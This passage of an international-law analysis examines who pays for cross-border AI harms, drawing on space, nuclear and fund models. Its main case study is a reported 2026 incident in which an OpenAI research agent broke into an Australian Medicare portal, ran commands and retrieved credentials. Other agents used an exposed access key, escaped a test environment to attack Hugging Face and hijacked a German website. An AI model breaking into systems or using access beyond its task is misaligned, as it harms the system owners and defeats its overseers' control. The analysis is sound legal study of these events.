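A court would still have to decide who pays how much. The Court said in its 2022 judgment that one actor may sometimes have to repair the whole injury, and that in other situations responsibility should be divided among the actors. If a court divided Peru's $30 million loss, it might order the United States to pay $10 million and the gang's host state $20 million. If it held both fully responsible, Peru could claim the full $30 million from either state, but could not recover more than that in total.

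Full responsibility is easier to justify if either government could have prevented the whole loss. If the host state's delay merely prolonged the attack by a week, that state should pay only for the extra week's damage, because the court can separate it from the rest. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice confirmed that an injured state can pursue one responsible state without pursuing all of them, so Peru would not have to identify every government at fault before bringing a claim.

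### Liability for damage in space law

Some treaties avoid disputes over carelessness by requiring payment even when nobody has broken a rule. The climate opinion did not address this kind of liability, and no general rule imposes it on the home states of AI companies. Governments would have to create it by treaty or in their own laws.

The 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, even if a private company owned the object. The claimant does not have to prove fault. Launching states include those that launch an object or pay for the launch, and those whose territory or facilities are used for it. If an object has several launching states, each is liable for the full amount.

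States have made one formal claim under the Convention. On 24 January 1978, the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite *Cosmos 954* broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent almost 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed about 6 million of it. In 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability. Canada recovered about half its claim and about a fifth of its costs, even though the rule was in its favour and nobody doubted whose satellite it was.

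A similar rule for AI would help Peru when a developer's own agent escapes, because Peru would not have to find out what American inspectors knew or which rules they should have made. The rule would also be fair in one respect, since the home state collects taxes from its AI companies and the hospital's patients never agreed to the risk.

The rule would work badly for published models. Peru would still have to prove that a particular model caused the damage, and software leaves no physical evidence comparable to radioactive satellite debris. The home state would also face unlimited liability for what millions of strangers did with a file it could not recall. Governments would be very unlikely to accept that, and if they did, they might ban all open-weight models, including useful and fairly harmless ones. The Convention also defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or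 damage to property, so an AI treaty that copied this definition might not cover stolen tax records.

### Nuclear liability and insurance

The nuclear liability treaties put the main burden on the company. Under the 1960 Paris Convention and the 1963 Vienna Convention, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault, and victims generally cannot sue the plant's designers or suppliers. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. In return, the treaties allow limits on how much the operator has to pay and how long victims have to claim. Under the Vienna Convention, the state must provide the money up to the payment limit if the operator's insurance or other security is inadequate.

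Tran describes an American law with a similar purpose, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies had hesitated to build nuclear reactors because one accident could cost more than they or their insurers could pay. The Act required operators to buy $50 million to $65 million of private insurance and added a federal guarantee above that amount.

For AI, the main attraction is that a hospital would know whom to sue without having to work out whether the developer, the cloud provider or the company that built the agent was at fault. An insurer that expected to pay for break-ins would also have a reason to check test environments before selling a policy.

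But a nuclear plant has one known operator, who needs a licence. If the law treated the person running an AI model as the operator, Peru would have to collect from the criminal gang. If it made the developer liable for every copy, few companies could afford to publish a capable model. The Vienna Convention offers a compromise for theft, under which a plant's operator can remain liable for an accident with stolen nuclear material up to 20 years after the theft. A developer could similarly remain liable for stolen weights, though a two-year limit might be more sensible because comparable models appear so quickly.

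A limit on liability may also leave victims unpaid after a disaster, and a treaty helps only if the right states join. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear liability convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and it paid nothing to farmers abroad whose produce was contaminated.

### The 2006 principles

The International Law Commission tried a more general approach in its 2006 principles on the allocation of loss from hazardous activities. Under these principles, states *should* ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims of cross-border damage. A state should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require insurance or other security, and give foreign victims the same access to its courts as its own citizens. If these measures are not enough, it should ensure that additional money is available.

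This is the easiest model for a government to adopt, because it can pass the law without waiting for a treaty. The United States could require frontier developers to insure against damage by their own agents and let the Peruvian hospital sue in an American court. Extra funds would also fill a gap like the one in seabed mining, where victims may go unpaid if the miner has no money and its sponsoring state had met its duty of due diligence.

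The principles are not binding, however, and like the Commission's articles on prevention, they cover only damage caused through an activity's physical consequences. They also define the operator as the person in command or control of the activity when the accident happens, which for a published model is normally the user. The Commission allows a state to place liability on someone else where appropriate, so a government could choose the developer, but it would have to decide for how long and for which uses the developer would be liable.

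### A compensation fund

Tran argues that writers on AI have focused on preventing harm and neglected how to compensate victims, especially across borders. Tran compares vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear accidents and environmental damage, and finds useful ideas in strict liability and shared funds, but does not propose a particular institution because rivalry between governments makes a binding agreement unlikely.

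During the Covid-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove anyone's fault. This helped people in countries with weak courts and insurance markets, who would also struggle to get compensation after an AI accident. Tran is doubtful about using public money to compensate people harmed by AI. Governments wanted vaccines distributed quickly to protect everyone, whereas private companies develop AI largely for profit. If taxpayers covered the losses, companies would keep the gains and have less reason to be careful. Tran sees a better case for public money when a government has deployed the system or is closely involved in developing it.

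Tran considers one possibility, a layered arrangement in which private insurers would pay first, a national fund would cover larger losses, and a group of states would provide the final guarantee. A levy on developers could finance the fund and answer much of the objection to using public money. Shipping offers a precedent, since companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea finance an international fund for victims of tanker spills.

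Once a capability has spread, claims against a single home state are at their weakest, and a shared fund would work better. The Peruvian hospital would have to show that it had suffered an AI-enabled attack, but not which model the gang had used or whether another would have worked as well. Even proving that AI had played a part could be difficult, however, and a fund that accepted weak evidence might end up compensating victims of ordinary cybercrime around the world.

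The levy would also have to be higher for developers with poor safety records, or careful companies would subsidise careless ones. Developers in states outside the scheme would pay nothing, but their published models could still cause losses the fund had to cover. The United States has never joined the international oil spill fund and relies on its own. If either the United States or China stayed out of an AI fund, companies from the other would have a strong argument for refusing to pay.

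## The 2026 breach of an Australian government portal, tested against the duty

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. It gave the model research questions like those users might ask, including how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI expected the model to answer from published statistics. Instead, an agent broke into a government website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

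### What the agent did

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Researchers use it to look up aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way, without an account or password, to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page.

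OpenAI says the agent ran commands on the server, wrote files to it, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. But in its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI had written that it found no evidence of access to credentials. Stolen credentials can open other systems, and it is not clear what these ones opened, although the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records, and Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) adds that the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims.

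OpenAI's models also visited three other public bodies' websites. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. They retrieved configuration details and logs from a New South Wales crime statistics office through its public mapping tool. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to get past access controls but obtained only data that appears to have been public. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the three visits appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but that is a generous description of using an exposed access key.

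### How Australia found out

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
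| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI said it waited until September to report the breach because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed its report to a mailbox that staff checked once a day, where members of the public report security flaws.

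Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. The company's security team had known about the break-in for weeks by then, but Marles said Altman did not mention it. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it at the time.

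Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", set up a taskforce and ordered a forensic investigation. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, and promised technical help and an Australian task force with independent experts. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports.

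On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders assessing the legal claim rely heavily on OpenAI's account.

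The American measure closest in time was the White House accord of 29 September, which came less than a week after Albanese's announcement but also followed many other incidents. If American officials have apologised to Australia or denied responsibility, their statements would be useful evidence of how they see their duty.

### The Hugging Face and German incidents

The attack on Hugging Face happened in mid-July, after agents broke out of a closed test environment. According to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, detection took about a week. Because Hugging Face is an American company, the attack gives no foreign government an obvious claim.

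The German incident happened before the Australian breach but stayed secret for longer. The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), cites a Reuters report from September that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents. Germany would have one advantage over Australia in bringing a claim because it has said publicly that due diligence applies to cyberspace. But its claim would be weaker if the website was private.

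### Whether the break-in was an American act

Cory Alpert, a researcher who worked in the Biden White House, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered the intrusion. On the known facts, none of the attribution rules applies, just as none applied to the companies' other test break-ins.

This could change if Australia discovered a contract under which American officials controlled the training runs, or learned that an American agency had taken over the agent's access to the server. Both are improbable because the agent was looking for information on spending on skin medicines. Australia would do better to concede that the break-in was a private act and complain about what American authorities failed to do.

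### Whether the United States owed a duty

The harm-prevention rule gives Australia little help, because courts have accepted it for environmental damage and the agent caused none. Even if a court extended the rule to software, Australia would still have to show a risk of *significant* harm. American lawyers could quote Australia's own leaders against it, since Albanese called the portal "non-sensitive" and Marles described the impact as "relatively minor".

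Australia could answer that the diligence required depends on the danger at the time, whatever the outcome. An agent that can run commands on a government server might have deleted the server's files, and the damage was small partly because of what this server held. This is a good answer to the argument about the significance of the harm, but it doesn't show that the rule covers software.

The *Corfu Channel* principle is more promising because it protects the rights of states in general. Australia would say that the agent violated its sovereignty over a government server. Governments disagree about such claims because a binding rule of sovereignty would protect a state from foreign intrusions but also restrict its own cyber operations abroad (Kurosaki, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, 2026). The United States and Australia both conduct such operations, so both have mixed interests in a strict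 rule.

In 2016, the US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that a remote cyber operation on another state's territory does not automatically violate international law. He thought this was clearest when the operation had minimal effects or none. The United States would say copying aggregate health statistics is such a case.

In an EJIL: Talk! post, van Benthem sets aside the dispute over whether the rule exists and examines what would violate it. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which the post follows, an operation can violate the rule by infringing a state's territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping an inherently governmental function. The Manual's experts agreed that physical damage could infringe territorial integrity, and that a loss of functionality sometimes could, but they reached no consensus about lesser effects. The agent copied files and created new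 ones but, as far as is known, did not stop the portal from working. Australia's claim would be stronger if Services Australia had to close the portal for a long time to repair it, or if the agent had altered official statistics.

Van Benthem also asks whether a state can violate another's sovereignty unintentionally. The post's example is a state that uses an AI model to defend itself, and the model interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. That state is using its own AI, whereas OpenAI's agent belonged to a company, so the question about intent applies only partly here. Australia would need to show that an unintended private intrusion can still be contrary to its rights.

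Canada's claim over the satellite *Cosmos 954* offers some support for this. Canada argued that the satellite's entry and the radioactive debris it left had violated Canadian sovereignty, although the Soviet Union plainly had not wanted it to crash there. The Soviet Union paid without admitting liability, which left the point unsettled, and the satellite belonged to a state rather than a private company.

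Australia's past statements are another difficulty. In its 2017 cyber strategy, Australia said that a state should take reasonable steps against an *internationally wrongful act* from its territory if it knows of the act and can stop it. Like the UN's voluntary norm, that wording seems to exclude a break-in by a private actor without state help. The United States could therefore fairly ask why it should owe Australia more than Australia had said states should do. Australia could reply that it was describing one case without ruling out others.

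The United States has the stronger argument on the June facts. The argument would be much closer if the affected state had a clearer record of supporting the duty, or if its server had stopped working.

### What Washington knew

Even if a court found that a duty existed, Australia would still have to show what American officials knew, or should have known, before the break-in.

They certainly knew that AI was making hacking faster. Australia's government had issued an advisory by 28 May. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* quotes an annex warning that AI was cutting the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from days to hours. On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand gave a similar warning in a joint statement, which ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) summarises. The statement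 came four days after the break-in, but the agencies must have known about the danger before they wrote it.

Věra Jourová, a former vice-president of the European Commission, writes in *Čekáme na AI Černobyl, ale nemusíme* that the Trump administration had blocked foreign states from using Anthropic's Fable model before the agencies issued their warning. She makes the claim in a single sentence of an opinion column. If this is right, the United States was able to act quickly against an AI company when it thought the danger serious enough.

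All of this concerns attackers who use AI. It is much weaker evidence that officials should have expected a developer's own agent to break into a government server while answering a harmless question. Two missing facts could strengthen Australia's case:

- **The German incident.** It happened in the spring, so OpenAI or an American agency may have known about it before 18 June. Nobody has established when either found out.
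- **OpenAI's reports to California.** If one of the summaries of internal risks that OpenAI must send the state described agents that ignored access restrictions, Australia could treat California's knowledge as that of the United States.

After the disclosures that began in July, the United States could no longer claim not to know. A careful government would have asked OpenAI whether its agents had entered any other systems, including foreign ones. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team could have told American officials about the Australian break-in. Australia therefore has a stronger complaint about US conduct in August and September than about US conduct before the break-in.

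### Which measures were reasonable

OpenAI wanted the agent to find public information online, so a rule that dangerous tests must stay off the internet would not have fitted this case well. A regulator could instead have allowed such agents to read web pages but required the company to block them from sending commands to servers, halt a run when a website refused access, and check the logs within days.

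OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, which suggests that such safeguards were feasible in June. The United States could answer that feasible safeguards become obvious only after an accident, and that Australia's own government had no such rule. It could add that reviewing billions of runs takes time. Australia might reply that a company able to start billions of runs should be able to watch them as they happen. A court would need to know what monitoring OpenAI had in June and why it missed the break-in, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

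I expect a court would forgive a state for having no detailed rule on agents in June. The lack of a duty to report break-ins is harder to excuse, because such a duty would place little burden on companies and governments already impose similar ones on companies whose own systems have been hacked. But before the summer of 2026, few lawmakers had considered the possibility that a company might hack somebody else by accident. A reporting rule would also only have shortened Australia's wait, without keeping the agent out.

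### Who should have warned Canberra

OpenAI was best placed to give the warning, since it had the logs and knew which server its agent had entered. It could have telephoned the Australian Signals Directorate in August, before finishing its investigation. In its apology, it accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The United States had its own duty to warn only if its officials knew about the break-in or should have known. It is unclear when OpenAI first told an American agency about Australia. If it did so in August and officials kept quiet until September, Australia's best claim would be that they acted like the Albanian authorities who let British ships sail into a minefield.

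If OpenAI told no American agency, Australia would have to argue that the United States should have made it report, and there is good evidence for that argument. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament in October that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of a break-in by their agents. Both said they would welcome a law that required it, so the United States could hardly argue that a reporting duty was impractical.

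American lawyers would also point to Australia's own delays. Its systems did not detect the intrusion for twelve weeks, its staff took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. These delays do not excuse OpenAI for knowing and staying silent for four weeks, but they make it harder to show that the silence caused any loss. Australia would need evidence that somebody else used the flaw between mid-August and mid-September, or that the delay made the repairs more expensive.

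### What Australia could ask for

The simplest remedy is a diplomatic protest. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, an injured state that wants to hold another responsible must give it notice of the claim. Albanese's complaint to Altman does not count as notice to the United States. A letter to the State Department could set out the facts, ask when officials learned of the break-in and reserve Australia's rights. The letter would also make it harder for the United States to claim ignorance if a similar breach happened again.

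Australia could also demand cessation, meaning an end to any continuing breach of duty. The agent left the portal long ago, but a failure to regulate can continue for years. If the United States has a duty to make developers report such incidents, it remains in breach until it does so. Australia could ask for a binding reporting rule and an assurance that American agencies will pass on reports about Australian systems.

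Reparation for the June break-in would be modest. Australia could ask the American government for an apology, since OpenAI's apology covers only OpenAI's conduct. It could also claim the cost of the forensic investigation if it proved that American carelessness had caused the break-in. The Commission's articles allow a court to reduce reparation when the injured state's own negligence contributed to the injury. That rule could apply here because the portal was a dated system, and the advisory online by 28 May had urged agencies to replace or isolate such systems. A court would probably also refuse to award the cost of moving the portal's data to a better platform, as Australia should have done that anyway.

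Countermeasures go further, because they would normally break an obligation to the other state and are lawful only because that state broke one first. For example, Australia might suspend a trade concession it owed the United States by treaty. The Commission's articles allow countermeasures only to make the responsible state meet its obligations, not to punish it. Australia would first have to call on the United States to comply, give notice of its plans and offer to negotiate, although it could take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measures would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they could not involve force.

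If Australia suspended the concession, it would be acting on its own judgment of a disputed duty. If a court later found that the United States had owed no such duty, the suspension would itself be unlawful. Australia can avoid this risk through retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation. For example, it could stop buying OpenAI's products or favour other firms for the data centres proposed on its land.

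No court could readily hear the dispute. The International Court of Justice can decide a case between two states only if both consent. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during its dispute with Nicaragua, so it would have to agree to this case or be bound by a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. Australia and the United States are both parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but that treaty sends a dispute to the Court only if both sides agree. An Australian court would almost certainly find that the United States had immunity as a foreign state.

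Australia could try to persuade the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as governments did over climate change. The United States could not veto the request. An opinion might settle whether due diligence covers software, but the Court would be unlikely to use it to decide what American officials had done wrong in the Medicare case.

### Why Australia dealt with the company

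In the first weeks, Australia needed the logs, the engineers and the power to stop the agent, and OpenAI had all three. OpenAI also does business in Australia, where parliament can regulate it and a committee could question its executives. Australia could deal with the company in these ways without arguing that the United States was responsible under international law. A claim against the United States would have required evidence that Australia lacked, and it would have meant accusing a close ally. Alpert expects the alliance to shape Australia's response. Australia was already at odds with American technology companies over its ban on social media for children under 16 and its copyright rules.

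Australia was cautious even with the company. Marles had said in September that the break-in raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. But HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A planned review of the criminal law may produce an offence of failing to prevent such conduct. Such an offence would work much like due diligence between states, since prosecutors could hold the company responsible for its own carelessness without proving that it intended the break-in.

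Australia had ample practical reasons to approach OpenAI, whatever it believed about the law, so its conduct does not show that it thinks the United States owed it nothing. It has not lost its claim either, because under the Commission's articles a state gives up a claim by waiving it or by conduct that amounts to accepting that the claim has lapsed, and a few months of dealing with OpenAI is neither.

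If Germany, Australia and other affected states keep taking such complaints only to the companies, American lawyers will be able to argue that governments do not regard the home state as responsible. Australia could easily weaken that argument by sending a short note reserving its rights.

### The same breach in a hospital in 2027

Suppose that in May 2027 another experimental OpenAI agent is looking for Australian health statistics. It finds a similar flaw in the reporting page of a public hospital network, and its commands crash the patient records system. For three days, the hospitals cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere, and two patients die because treatment comes too late.

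The break-in would still be a private act, so Australia would again have to complain about American omissions, but it would have a much stronger argument that a duty applied. The hospitals' computers would have stopped working, an effect that the *Tallinn Manual* experts could accept as a violation of sovereignty. Deaths and cancelled operations would also meet the Manual's requirement of serious consequences. The United States could still deny that any binding duty covers software, but it could no longer call the effects minimal.

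A government service has already suffered a loss on this scale. In late November 2026, a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions locked people out of the online systems for pensions and other benefits. ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI had enabled the attack. The attack makes the hospital example easy to believe, although an AI-enabled attack differs from an agent straying from its task.

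Australia would no longer have much trouble showing that the United States knew of the risk. American officials would have had most of a year to study the Medicare break-in, which involved the same developer, the same kind of task and the same country. They would also know which safeguards OpenAI had adopted afterwards. If the US federal government had still done nothing beyond the accord, Australia could ask why it had not made those safeguards compulsory or sent anyone to check them. Australia's case would also be fairly strong on causation, because no criminal or later developer would be involved between the company and the hospital.

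The United States would not automatically be responsible. Suppose Congress had passed a good law in early 2027, inspectors had tested OpenAI's controls in April, and the agent had found a way round them that no expert had foreseen. The United States would then probably have met its duty, even though two people had died. A court might also reduce any compensation because of Australia's own conduct, if the hospital network had ignored the lessons of 2026 and left an old reporting page open to the internet.

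The warning could still fail to reach Australia in time. New York's 72-hour rule and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life will both be in force by then, but neither requires anyone to notify the Australian government. The hospitals would need to know within minutes whether the agent was still running. Australia's planned law could require foreign developers to notify the government directly, but this would help only if parliament had passed the law and OpenAI complied.

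A controversial doctrine of self-defence would give Australia very weak grounds for using force. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) describes the doctrine, under which a state may defend itself against a private group on another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. The doctrine requires an armed attack by the group. A research agent that crashes a hospital's computers by accident fits that requirement very poorly, and the United States would be able to shut the agent down.

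Countermeasures would be more realistic than in 2026, since a proportionate response to two deaths and three days of disruption could be larger. Australia would still have to judge for itself whether the United States had broken the law, because the deaths would not give any court jurisdiction. The patients' families might have more success suing OpenAI.
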